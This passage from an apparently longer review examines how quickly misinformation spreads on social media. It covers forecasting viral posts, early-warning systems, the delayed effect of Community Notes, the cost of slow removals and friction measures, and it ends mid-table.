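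Coordinated accounts can also fake the responses that a ranking system uses to promote posts. Li and Gao argue that their threshold rule would be hard to manipulate because replies take more effort than likes, but that argument is less convincing now that language models can write the replies. In one campaign that OpenAI investigated, the operators used ChatGPT to write many of the comments on their own posts. Two of their TikTok videos collected a combined 25,000 likes, though OpenAI warned that some of the engagement was probably fake.

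### Events about which little is known

After an earthquake or an attack, many people look for information at the same time and reliable reports are scarce. A false claim then has a large audience and little competition. Fact-checkers can't help much at first, because the facts they need may not be known yet. Starbird and colleagues include uncertainty among the factors that help a rumour spread.

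Data that isolate this effect are hard to find. In the Weibo study, items about emergencies were more likely to be false, but they got fewer reposts once Chuai and Zhao adjusted for emotion and other factors. Chuai and Zhao call the two results inconsistent, but both could be right if emergencies produce many rumours that compete for the same readers. False claims about an emergency could then spread quickly as a group even if the average post got few reposts.

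Events also speed up accurate posts. In the Chilean data, some of the largest true threads discussed the country's first COVID-19 alert. To show that uncertainty favours falsehood, a study would need to compare true and false claims about the same event, hour by hour, as official information came out. The timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on what people posted the day before, so comparing the same accounts before and after one would come reasonably close to a randomised experiment.

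### What generative AI changes

Generative AI shortens the time it takes to make a convincing image, video or article, so a fake can appear while an event is still news. It also lets one person publish many versions of a claim, translate them, and use software agents to run the accounts that post them. These extra versions can make a narrative spread faster even if no single post does.

There is some evidence that the volume of misleading AI-generated media has grown. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers more than 150,000 misleading image and video posts on X with Community Notes, using data up to January 2026. It classifies 16% of the image posts and 13% of the video posts as AI-generated. The monthly number of notes about AI-generated media often jumped after companies released new tools, including the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Wider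 access to the tools probably explains much of this, although note writers may also have become more alert to AI.

AI-generated posts also made up a larger share of the most popular posts than of all posts. For each month, Chrysidis and colleagues identified the 1% of posts with the most reposts, likes and replies, and divided the AI-generated share of that group by the AI-generated share of all posts. The ratio averaged 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos. If 16% of a month's image posts were AI-generated, a ratio of 1.56 would put their share of the top 1% at 25%. Likes contributed more to the result than reposts or replies did, so it may reflect amusement more than a desire to share.

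Drolsbach and colleagues found a smaller difference in a sample of misleading posts from 2023 to January 2025, 7.3% of which were AI-generated. The AI-generated posts got 40% more impressions than the others. After adjustment for the content and the author's account, the differences were 12% for impressions and 16% for reposts. The AI-generated posts tended to come from accounts with fewer followers, so a large existing audience does not explain their success.

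Realism doesn't obviously explain it either. A language model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others. The AI-generated posts were also nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment. More believable posts generally got fewer likes and impressions. The ratings are imperfect, partly because the researchers had told the model that every post was misleading. Still, many of the AI-generated posts may have spread because they were funny or striking, without fooling many of the people who shared them.

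Both studies include only posts that someone wrote a note about, which could exaggerate the advantage of AI-generated posts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated videos received their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for videos with a false caption. If users tend to overlook AI-generated posts until they become popular, the unpopular ones will be missing from the data. Both studies also use engagement totals, so neither shows that AI-generated posts spread sooner. Neither study isolates the effect of translation or faster production.

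Investigations of influence campaigns start from the people producing the content, so they also find posts that failed to spread. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies. An earlier network posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook, and OpenAI found none with ten or more replies, likes or shares.

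The Iranian operators did better with older methods. Posing as seven journalists, they placed nearly 100 articles, counting republished ones, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. But the articles appeared over 15 months, at a rate of six or seven a month, which doesn't fit a campaign that relies on speed.

A Russian campaign in the same report had more success. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A few of these falsehoods spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. Antoniuk does not say how quickly they spread or how much the AI contributed. The campaign also had a fake research centre, whose staff in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

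Automation may help such campaigns later. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Such software makes it easier to publish more posts, but the campaigns above struggled to get real people to share them. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, and it may miss some whose fake accounts are harder to distinguish from real users.

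## Can fast spread be predicted from early signs?

Early signs allow a rough forecast of how much further a post will spread, and monitoring systems can often detect a growing narrative before it peaks. Neither ability helps much in judging whether the content is false. These are three separate tasks, and a system that does one well may fail at the others.

A University of Chicago thesis, *Early Diffusion Signals for Predicting Reach and Veracity* (2026), tried two of these tasks on FibVID, the collection of pandemic-era tweets mentioned earlier. A simple regression using the first 180 messages of each cascade explained 89% of the variation in how far cascades eventually spread. The same kind of early data barely separated false cascades from true ones. The best model had an AUC of 0.59, meaning it would pick out the false cascade from a pair of one false and one true 59% of the time, compared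 with 50% for guessing.

The 89% figure is less useful than it sounds, because a cascade with 180 messages is already spreading quickly. Moderators need forecasts made after a fixed amount of time, and those were generally weaker.

### Forecasting growth from the first shares

One approach is to estimate a post's infectivity, the chance that someone who sees it will share it. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* describes how an earlier model, SEISMIC, does this. It divides the number of shares so far by the number of chances that followers have had to share:

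*p* = *N* / Σ *d*ᵢ*Φ*(*s* − *T*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of shares by time *s*, *d*ᵢ is the number of followers of an account that shared at time *T*ᵢ, and *Φ* is the fraction of followers' reactions that normally arrive between *T*ᵢ and *s*. If the accounts that have shared a post have 20,000 followers in total, and half of those followers' reactions should have arrived by now, there have been about 10,000 chances for a follower to share it, so 20 shares give an estimate of 0.2%.

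Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2019), in *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, estimated infectivity from the first 50 retweets of each cascade. They trained a classifier to predict which cascades would end up among the largest 30%, 20% or 10%. Adding infectivity usually improved predictions more than adding information about how early sharers were distributed across communities, and using both worked best.

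The infectivity estimates were poor. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true infectivity, the estimates explained only 5% of its variation. Giving the classifier the true values improved its predictions further, so noise in the early counts was one limit on accuracy. Waiting for 50 retweets also rules out most posts, because fewer than one in ten cascades in the data had any retweets.

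Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, instead observed FibVID cascades for a fixed 30 minutes, including those with no retweets, and predicted how many more tweets each would gain. They trained the model on 236 claims and tested it on 59 others, so it could not benefit from having been trained on the same claims. The number of tweets in the first half hour explained 31% of the variation in later growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

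The team then added two measures of how the early tweets were arranged. Structural entropy is higher when they are spread over more reshare steps:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the fraction of tweets that are *k* steps from the original. If 15 people retweet a post directly, its entropy is 0.34 bits. If five people retweet it, five more retweet from them and another five from those, there are still 15 retweets but the entropy is 1.82 bits. The other measure, temporal entropy, is higher when the retweets arrive evenly over the half hour.

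Together, the two measures raised the share of variation explained from 31% to only 32%. Among the 97 test cascades that already had at least 15 tweets, they raised it from 25% to 40%. Both improvements are uncertain enough that the real gain could be zero. Even the best model's forecasts were off by 72 tweets on average.

### Facebook's forecasts

Platforms can do better because they have view counts and the history of each account. The Facebook model in *Popularity Prediction* forecasts a post's views over any future period. One part of it predicts *V*, the number of new views over a fixed reference period *δ*\*, such as a day. Another predicts *α*, the rate at which the post's growth will die down. The forecast for any other period *δ* is then:

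new views = *V* × (1 − e^(−*αδ*)) / (1 − e^(−*αδ*\*))

Suppose the model predicts 10,000 new views over the next 24 hours, and *α* is 0.1 per hour. The formula then gives about 4,960 views in the next six hours and about 11,000 over the rest of the post's life. The time needed to make a forecast doesn't grow with the number of views, whereas SEISMIC has to process every past event.

The model uses 1,889 inputs that describe the post, the page that published it and people's engagement with both. Engagement with the post matters most for short-term forecasts. The characteristics of the page and engagement with its other content are better predictors of how long growth will last.

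Researchers at Meta and the London School of Economics tested the model on 100,000 posts by public pages from October 2020. They compared its forecasts of final views with those of a version of SEISMIC adapted for Facebook.

| Forecasts | Median error, Facebook model | Median error, adapted SEISMIC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57% | 70% |
| Posts with fewer than 1,000 views | 65% | 80% |
| Posts with more than 1,000 views | 55% | 69% |
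| Made in the first 24 hours | 45% | 67% |
| Made later | 57% | 74% |

With a 57% error, the forecast for a post that ends up with 100,000 views would be either 43,000 or 157,000. The model was better at ranking posts, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual views, and reviewers mainly need the ranking to decide which posts to check first.

The researchers followed posts for up to two months. Some posts kept gaining views for far longer than most, but on average the rate of new views declined roughly exponentially over several days.

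The model's formula has that decline built in, as does the simple Hawkes model described earlier. The model can revise its forecast when engagement jumps, but it can't predict that a post will speed up. It therefore estimates future views rather than acceleration potential.

It is also unclear how well the model works on misinformation, because moderators had reviewed and cleared all the posts in this test. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero, 2025) used likes on the first few tweets about a news item to predict whether the item would be in the top 5% by total likes. For true items, the AUC rose from 0.69 with one tweet to 0.91 with ten. For false items, it fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The two tests were not equally demanding, since the top 5% began at about 59,000 likes for true items and 2,800 for false ones. Still, a forecasting model that works on ordinary news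 needs a separate test on false claims.

### Detecting a narrative before it peaks

A forecast for one post can miss a claim that is spreading through many. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2026), in *Predicting narrative virality on social media streams for pre-peak misinformation triage*, built a system that follows whole narratives. A summary on Fabio Giglietto's research-notes website, which is the source of the figures below, describes five steps:

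1. Software groups posts with similar meanings as they arrive.
2. A detector looks for unusual jumps in each group's hourly tweets and engagement.
3. A language model rewrites the group's message as a single plain claim.
4. After six more hours of data, a forecasting model predicts how much of the narrative's spread is still to come. The researchers call this measure the Post-Detection Spread Ratio.
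5. Another model rates whether the claim is worth checking, based on whether it is checkable and verifiable and how much harm it could do.

The team tested the system on 1.52 million tweets about US politics from October and November 2020. The detector flagged 97.9% of events before their peak, with a median lead of 23 hours. The forecast needs six more hours of data, which leaves about 17 hours to use it.

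False narratives peaked after about 1.5 days, while fact-checkers took a median of about 4.5 days to publish. A 17-hour lead can't close that gap if the checking itself takes days. But some of the 4.5 days probably passes before anyone notices the claim or decides to investigate it, and an alert could shorten that delay.

The forecasts of remaining spread were no more precise than those for single posts. The best-fitting model explained 34% of the variation, and simple models predicted better than both neural networks and Hawkes models. Data on which accounts spread a claim and when they posted improved the forecasts, but the content hardly helped. The system produced about 500 candidates. If the data cover the full two months, that is eight or nine a day, which a fact-checking team could plausibly look through. Six professional fact-checkers approved of the structure of the system's reports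 but rated the virality forecast as the least valuable component.

A longer warning may be possible when a narrative moves between platforms. *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (2025) builds a network that links users who engage with the same narratives, even if they use different platforms and have never interacted. If a user's closest neighbours in the network take up a new narrative, the system predicts that the user will too. The researchers tested the system by replaying 5.7 million posts from the 2024 US election in time order.

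*What if we could see disinformation coming*, an article from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, describes one case in which a system flagged the false claim about immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, on Telegram on September 2, 2024, and predicted that it would appear on X within three days. The claim appeared there on September 5. Posts about it reached 1,100 by September 6 and passed 9,000 by September 7, doubling about every eight hours.

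This is an impressive example, but the researchers applied the system to Springfield when they already knew the claim had spread. Editors and fact-checkers would also need to know how many other Telegram narratives the system flagged that never spread on X.

### Watching well-connected accounts

Another way to get early warning is to watch people who tend to see things first. According to the friendship paradox, a person's friends have, on average, more friends than that person does, because people with many friends appear on many friend lists. For example, in a group of five where one person knows the other four, who don't know each other, the average person has 1.6 friends. If each person averages their friends' friend counts, the mean of those five averages is 3.4. Well-connected people are likely to get information sooner because they receive it from more sources.

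*Friends as Sensors* used the paradox to choose accounts to monitor on X. The study started with a random sample of active English-speaking users. Because X no longer shows whom people follow, the study looked at which accounts these users had retweeted and randomly chose 10,000 of those accounts as "sensors". It collected posts from 9,121 of the sensors between June and October 2024. The average sensor had about 175 times as many total impressions as the average user in the random sample.

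When a link to a news site appeared in both groups, the sensors posted it a median of 70 minutes earlier than the other group and were first in 67% of comparisons. The sensors posted more links overall, which would have given them an unfair advantage, so the researchers compared equal numbers of links from each group. An earlier study cited in the paper found a lead of about seven days for hashtags, so the lead depends heavily on what is being tracked.

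Seventy minutes is close to the median half-life of an ordinary tweet, so the lead could matter. But the lead is only over random users and doesn't show how long remains before a link's sharing peaks. Part of it may also come from how the sensors were chosen. The researchers picked them from accounts that the random users had retweeted, apparently including retweets during the study period, and a retweet always comes after the original. A working system would have to choose its sensors in advance and test them on later news.

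The sensors' lead was almost unrelated to the reliability of the news source. The sensors gave early warning of news in general, so someone would still have to work out which items were false.

Identifying the people who are likely to spread falsehoods is a more direct approach, but it works badly when there is little data on them. In *SMSD*, Siddique, Bewong and colleagues (2026) divided the FibVID data into ten successive periods. They compared the recall (the percentage of actual spreaders found) of their system, SMSD, with that of an earlier one, CounterSpread.

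| Period | CounterSpread | SMSD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 76.1% |
| 7 | 81.9% | 91.6% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 90.0% |

The improvement in the first period may depend on very few people. A recall of 42.9% is three out of seven, and a simpler version of SMSD scored 28.6%, or two out of seven. Siddique and colleagues also don't report how many innocent users each system flagged in each period, and a system can get high recall by flagging nearly everyone.

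The results also depend on how users are labelled. In this comparison, the researchers called a user a "spreader" if more than half of the user's posts were about false claims, even if the posts debunked them. When they counted only users who mostly supported the claims, and also gave CounterSpread extra data on users' behaviour, first-period recall was 53% for CounterSpread and 62% for SMSD. The periods cover months of discussion, so even the first is much longer than the half hour in which Gupta and colleagues made their forecasts.

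### Early reactions are a poor guide to truth

Replies might be more useful than share counts for judging whether a claim is true, since some of the people replying may know that it is wrong. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 563 Twitter threads about rumours from six news events. They used a language model to label the stance, purpose and emotion of the first 15 replies in each thread. The median thread took 29 minutes to get 15 replies, so this evidence is available at about the same time as the growth forecast.

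On events outside its training data, the model had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Adding the language model's assessment of whether replies were accurate raised it to 0.56. Another analysis appeared to distinguish true from false threads much more clearly, but its ten measures were chosen from 1,094 candidates using the same threads on which they were then tested. With that many candidates, some will fit those threads by chance.

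Zhao and colleagues got much better results using the shape of Weibo cascades, but they waited five hours and included only items that eventually got hundreds of reposts.

Models that use the content of a post or article can do better, at least on standard datasets. Savatteri and colleagues trained classifiers on the text of news articles, and the best one matched one dataset's true and false labels almost perfectly. But the researchers split the articles at random, so the same outlet could appear in both the training and test data. The classifier may have learned the style of certain outlets, which would not help with a new claim from an unfamiliar account.

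A high growth forecast does not indicate falsehood either. *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026) ranked topics in tweets about COVID-19 and monkeypox by how viral they were. In two of its three datasets, some of the highly viral topics were largely factual. In the third, the topics it flagged were mostly misinformation. A team that treated virality as a warning of falsehood would have done well on the third dataset but wasted much of its time on the other two.

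### Why most alarms are false

Large spread is so rare that even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose that one post in 1,000 takes off. A detector flags 90% of the posts that will take off (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of those that won't (its specificity). Out of 100,000 posts, the results would be:

| | Takes off | Doesn't take off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
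| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or 1.8%. In general, if *b* is the fraction of posts that take off, the fraction of alarms that are right is:

sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

For half the alarms to be right, specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.9%.

Real detectors can raise fewer false alarms than this one, but they then miss more viral content. In one of Savatteri and colleagues' tests, about 5% of articles counted as viral. The best model's alarms were right 53% of the time, but it caught only 23% of the viral articles. If one article in 1,000 went viral and the model's error rates stayed the same, only 2% of its alarms would be right.

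The alarms in the example are still useful. A flagged post is about 18 times as likely to take off as a random one, and reviewers who look at only the flagged 5% will see 90% of the posts that will take off. But at two minutes per post, reviewing them would take about 170 hours. Removing posts because of an alarm alone would also be hard to justify, since 98% of the alarms are false.

A second test can help. If it had the same accuracy and made independent errors, it would cut the list to about 331 posts, of which 81, or about 24%, would take off. In practice, both tests will often misclassify the same posts. The second test may also need more data, and therefore more time.

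The example's original 5,085 alarms cover both true and false posts. If one in ten of the posts that take off is false, only nine of those alarms concern false posts that will take off. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend showing reviewers the growth forecast and the evidence about truth separately. A post with a high growth forecast and unclear truth may need a quick human check, while an obviously false post with a low forecast can usually wait. The researchers also warn against treating a low forecast as proof that a post is safe; in the example, ten posts take off without an alarm.

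A team that can check 50 posts a day can rank posts by forecast growth instead of using a yes-or-no detector. It can then drop the clearly harmless or true ones from the list and start checking at the top. It should also check a few random posts from lower down to test the ranking and find out what it missed.

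## How much does a delay in responding cost?

Once a Community Note appears on a misleading X post, people repost it about half as often as they otherwise would, or less. But the note lowers the post's total reposts by only about 12% to 15%, because most notes appear after most of the reposting is over.

### What notes prevent and what they miss

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) covers 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 for which users had written notes. These posts were reposted more than 431 million times in total. The researchers counted each post's reposts minute by minute for 36 hours. X displayed a note on 36,082 of the posts. On the rest, no note got enough support from raters to be shown.

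Comparing a post's reposts before and after a note would exaggerate the note's effect, because reposting slows as posts age anyway. The team therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They matched posts that had a displayed note with posts that had none but were similar in topic, tone and the author's following, then compared how much reposting slowed in each group from the same age onwards. If reposts of the noted posts fell from 100 an hour to 20, and those of the others fell from 100 to 50, the estimated effect would be a 60% cut, because 20 is 60% below 50.

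On average, notes cut later reposts by 61.2%. The effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour after a note appeared to 67.4% in the twelfth. It was weaker for posts by accounts with many followers, which can spread a claim fastest, and for posts about politics or health. Users were also more likely to delete their posts when a note was displayed.

The effect on a post's 36-hour total was much smaller, at 14.9% on average and 10.1% for the median post. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while the average half-life of reposts was 6.25 hours. Only 13.5% of helpful notes appeared within 5.75 hours.

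The 14.9% average gives every post equal weight. Posts averaged 1,792 reposts instead of a predicted 2,222, or 19% fewer, so notes seem to have prevented a larger share of reposts on popular posts. Perhaps popular posts attract note writers and raters sooner.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, by Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, reached similar results with a different method. The team tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, and 6,757 of them got a displayed note. For each noted post, the team built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without notes that had nearly matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts over time until the note appeared. The table compares the noted posts with their controls 48 hours after the note.

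| | Change in growth after the note | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The repost figure is close to Chuai and colleagues' estimates for the same four months, which ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%. Their overall figure is higher partly because notes became more effective over time.

Notes had much less effect on views than on reposts, so they do little to limit a post's reach. The averages imply that before notes appeared, the posts had already received 59% of the views they would have had without notes. Only about 37% of the posts' actual views came after the notes appeared, when people could read the correction with the post.

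Slaughter and colleagues also sorted the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took.

| Age of the post when the note appeared | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

In the slowest group, the note seems to have increased later views by 13.6% and later replies by 27%, perhaps by drawing attention to a post that people had forgotten. The groups may differ in other ways, so delay may not explain the whole pattern.

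A note's effect grows over the first few hours because each person who decides not to repost also prevents the reposts that theirs would have prompted. In an experiment by X that Slaughter and colleagues cite, notes reduced the chance that a user would like or repost a misleading post by 25% to 34%. In the Hawkes model described earlier, with a branching number of 0.5, the number of later reshares would fall by 46% if each share caused 30% fewer reshares.

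### The arithmetic of delay

A simple formula shows how these quantities fit together. If a response cuts later spread by a fraction *E*, arrives after a delay *d*, and the post has a half-life *h*, then:

share of total spread prevented = *E* × 2^(−*d*/*h*)

The formula assumes that the rate of reposting falls exponentially from the start, as it does on average in the simple Hawkes model with a branching number below 1. The table uses Chuai and colleagues' values of 0.612 for *E* and 6.25 hours for *h*.

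| Note appears after | Reposts still to come without a note | Reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 49% |
| 6.25 hours | 50% | 31% |
| 12 hours | 26% | 16% |
| 18.1 hours | 13% | 8% |
| 24 hours | 7% | 4% |

Saving the same amount of time prevents more reposts when the response is already quick. Suppose an early-warning system gave note writers a 70-minute head start, the median lead that *Friends as Sensors* found for well-connected accounts. A note due at two hours would then prevent 56% of reposts instead of 49%, but a note due at 18.1 hours would prevent 9% instead of 8%.

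The 8% figure is well below the 14.9% that Chuai and colleagues estimated, mainly because it applies to a note with the median delay of 18.1 hours, while theirs is an average across notes. Quick notes raise that average more than slow ones lower it. For example, if half of all notes appeared after six hours and half after 30, the average delay would be 18 hours. The formula gives 31% for the quick notes and 2% for the slow ones, which average to 17%, compared with 8% for a single note that appeared after 18 hours.

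The median cut of 10.1% is a fairer comparison for the formula's 8%. Reposts fading more slowly than the formula assumes could explain the remaining gap. If reposts followed the logarithmic curve that fitted many tweets' views, with the same half-life over 36 hours, 21% of them would come after 18.1 hours. A note at that point would prevent 13%.

Chuai and colleagues also simulated every note appearing two hours after the post. Total reposts fell by 52.3% in the simulation, while the formula gives 49%. They had found that earlier notes were more effective, and an *E* of 0.65 in the formula would close the gap.

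The simulated figure is less certain than the measured ones because only 5.2% of notes appeared within four hours, and the quickest took about 75 minutes. The main estimate of 61.2% also seems to come from notes that appeared between four and 24 hours after the post, since it uses four hourly readings before each note and 12 after it, and the data cover only 36 hours. In practice, notes could not simply appear at two hours, because people need time to write and rate them.

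### Why notes take so long

Writing a note and getting raters to agree on it both take hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Nearly 88% of the notes never got a verdict. For notes in general, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 6.2 hours from writing to helpful status.

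Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains part of the delay in rating. X's main scoring algorithm adjusts each rating for the rater's usual generosity and political leaning, then pulls the note's score towards zero if it has few ratings. To appear, a note with *k* ratings needs an average adjusted rating of at least:

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*)

A note with 10 ratings must average at least 0.76, but one with 50 needs only 0.47. A good note may therefore have to wait for more ratings, and it may never get them. Laprevotte examined older notes whose ratings were good enough but too few. About 44% of them got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

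Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as it was for five notes that X has already displayed. The comparison covers eight measures of support, opposition and the range of raters. Laprevotte tested this rule by replaying 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, of which X had displayed about 11%. For notes displayed by both X and the rule, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. For a note due at 18.1 hours, that would raise the share of reposts prevented by about one percentage point. The mean lead was 9.3 hours because X took very long to display some notes. The rule would also display 35,945 notes that X did not.

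AI can shorten the writing stage. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, though human raters still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the SpaceXAI staff who run the largest of these systems, reports that in June 2026 their system wrote 52% of all the notes that raters found helpful. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, the system was first 60% of the time.

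Being first to propose a note does not show how much sooner readers see one. The AI system considers a post only after users have requested a note or shown some other sign of doubt. The median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest list of such posts, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest, which requires the most requests. The note then needs about ten ratings. Miller and colleagues also cite an earlier field test by Li and Bakker in which an AI system was slower than human writers.

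Meta is considering expanding its version of Community Notes beyond the United States. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) expresses "serious doubts" that notes can deal with harmful misinformation, because they are slow and few of them appear. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict. It relied partly on research into similar systems and did not evaluate how well Meta's notes had worked in the United States. Meta agreed in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, to implement part of the Board's main recommendation and to consider the Board's criteria before expanding.

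### Removing posts

Removing a post stops all its later spread, so *E* is 1. With a half-life of 6.25 hours, a note prevents as many reposts as a removal made 4.4 hours later. A weaker response can therefore prevent more reposts than a stronger one if it comes soon enough.

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated the removal of whole narratives. They used about 10.5 million posts from 454 bursts of activity around false or misleading claims about the 2020 US election. Their model advances in five-minute steps and gives each claim a virality score, *v*. The score rises with the number of followers of the accounts that have just posted about the claim, and it fades with time. The expected number of posts in the next step is:

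exp(*α* + *βv*)

Here *α* and *β* are constants that the researchers fitted to each burst. Stopping all posts about a claim 30 minutes after the burst began reduced the total by 93.8%, and stopping them after four hours reduced it by 55.6%. With a half-life of five hours, the delay formula gives almost the same results, 93% and 57%.

These figures would apply to a platform that found and removed every post about every claim, including posts that only discuss the claim. If the platform acted on one burst in five, chosen at random, the expected cut at four hours would be about 11%.

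Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues studied more than 2 million Facebook posts from US news sources in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023). Posts got 90% of their engagement within 30 hours of being published. Before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, removals prevented 21% of the engagement that the researchers predicted the removed posts would get. Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack, and those removals prevented less than 1% of the predicted engagement.

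*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers illegal content, which includes copyright violations and terrorist material and is not the same as misinformation. It uses records that platforms submitted to a European Union database in 2024. The estimated average time from publication to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

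These averages are a poor guide to how quickly platforms remove false claims. For example, about 92% of the YouTube records concerned copyright. YouTube's hate speech removals took 12 days on average.

The team then simulated removals on a network of about 10,000 users. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it prevented about 95% or more of the spread. When it took a day, it cut reach and impressions by about 60%. When it took about 46 days, it barely changed the amount of illegal content in users' feeds.

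The 60% figure looks high, because the delay formula gives only 7% for a removal after 24 hours. Part of the reason is that removal times vary randomly in the simulation, so some posts disappear almost at once. If removal times follow the exponential pattern that Truong and colleagues assumed, with an average of *τ*, the expected share of spread prevented is:

1/(1 + 0.693*τ*/*h*)

With *τ* at 24 hours and *h* at 6.25 hours, this comes to 27%. The rest of the difference probably arises because simulated posts circulate for longer than typical misleading posts on X. The delay at which removal stops being worthwhile therefore depends on the platform and the content. Truong and colleagues also cite earlier studies of slow removal. One of these, Schneider and Rizoiu's *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023), likewise found that delay makes removal less effective.

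### Slowing posts without judging them

A platform can slow sharing without deciding whether a claim is true. WhatsApp limits how many contacts a user can forward a message to at once, and Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to add a comment before sharing a post. Such measures can apply from the moment of posting, so there is no delay in responding, but they also slow true posts.

Slowing reshares and reducing their number have different effects. The table uses the earlier Hawkes example, with a branching number of 0.9 and an average delay of ten minutes, and assumes the platform can respond after two hours.

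| Measure | Expected reshares in the first two hours | Expected reshares in total, if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| Average delay between reshares doubles to 20 minutes | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| One reshare in ten never happens | 3.8 | 4.3 |

Delaying the spread of misinformation helps only if somebody uses the extra time to respond, but a prompt that persuades some people not to share it reduces the total spread even if nobody responds.

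Measures that treat all posts alike could still reduce false content more than true content. For the fact-checked Twitter rumours discussed earlier, the Hawkes model gave an expected size of about 43 people for a false cascade and 8 for a true one. If a prompt stopped one retweet in ten, the false cascade would shrink by 81%, to about 8 people, and the true one by 42%, to about 5. This is only a calculation from old data, and because the branching numbers are so close to 1, small changes in them would alter the result a lot. It also assumes that the prompt discourages people equally from sharing true and false posts.

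*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) simulated obstacles to resharing, such as a short quiz. Obstacles alone reduced the number of posts but did not improve their average quality. That result was nearly inevitable, because in the model a post's quality was unrelated to how engaging it was, and the obstacles stopped good and bad posts equally often.

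The obstacles worked better when they taught users to choose posts by quality. If every user who met an obstacle learned from it, stopping one attempted reshare in ten raised average quality by more than a third. Stopping more didn't raise it further, because that also blocked people who had already learned to choose better posts. The simulation measured quality, not speed, so it doesn't show how much time such obstacles would gain.

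There is little evidence from real platforms. Jahn and colleagues report that Twitter's comment prompt had limited success, and that platforms disclose too little about their tests for outsiders to study those tests properly. They also cite a model by Jackson and colleagues in which limits on forwarding raised the proportion of true messages. The model assumes messages change each time someone passes them on, so its result may not apply when people forward an unchanged video or screenshot.

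A platform could instead slow only the posts that are rising fast, for example by no longer recommending them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this a virality circuit breaker. In their simulation, lowering every claim's virality score by 10% after four hours cut total posts by 45.3%, compared with 55.6% for complete removal.

The 10% reduction in *v* is a bigger intervention than it sounds because the number of posts depends exponentially on *v*. If *βv* is 5, the reduction lowers the expected posts in the next five minutes by 39%, and the model applies it again at every step. Showing a post to 10% fewer people would have a much smaller effect.

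Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated prompts that made all users less likely to share misinformation. A 10% cut in individual sharing lowered total posts by 26.4%, and a 20% cut lowered them by 40.3%.

A combination of modest measures did better, with a 53.3% cut. It included the 10% prompt, bans on some repeat offenders, and circuit breakers on 5% of content after two hours. The platform then removed a fifth of that content at four hours. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could test these ideas only in simulation, as Li and Gao did with their ranking threshold.

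### Speed, mistakes and free expression

Faster decisions are usually less certain. Suppose a platform reviews 100 suspicious posts, half of them false, and removes those it judges false. The posts have a half-life of 6.25 hours and would all spread equally far if left up. A quick review after two hours is right 80% of the time, and a careful one after 18 hours is right 98% of the time.

| | Quick review | Careful review |
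|---|---|---|
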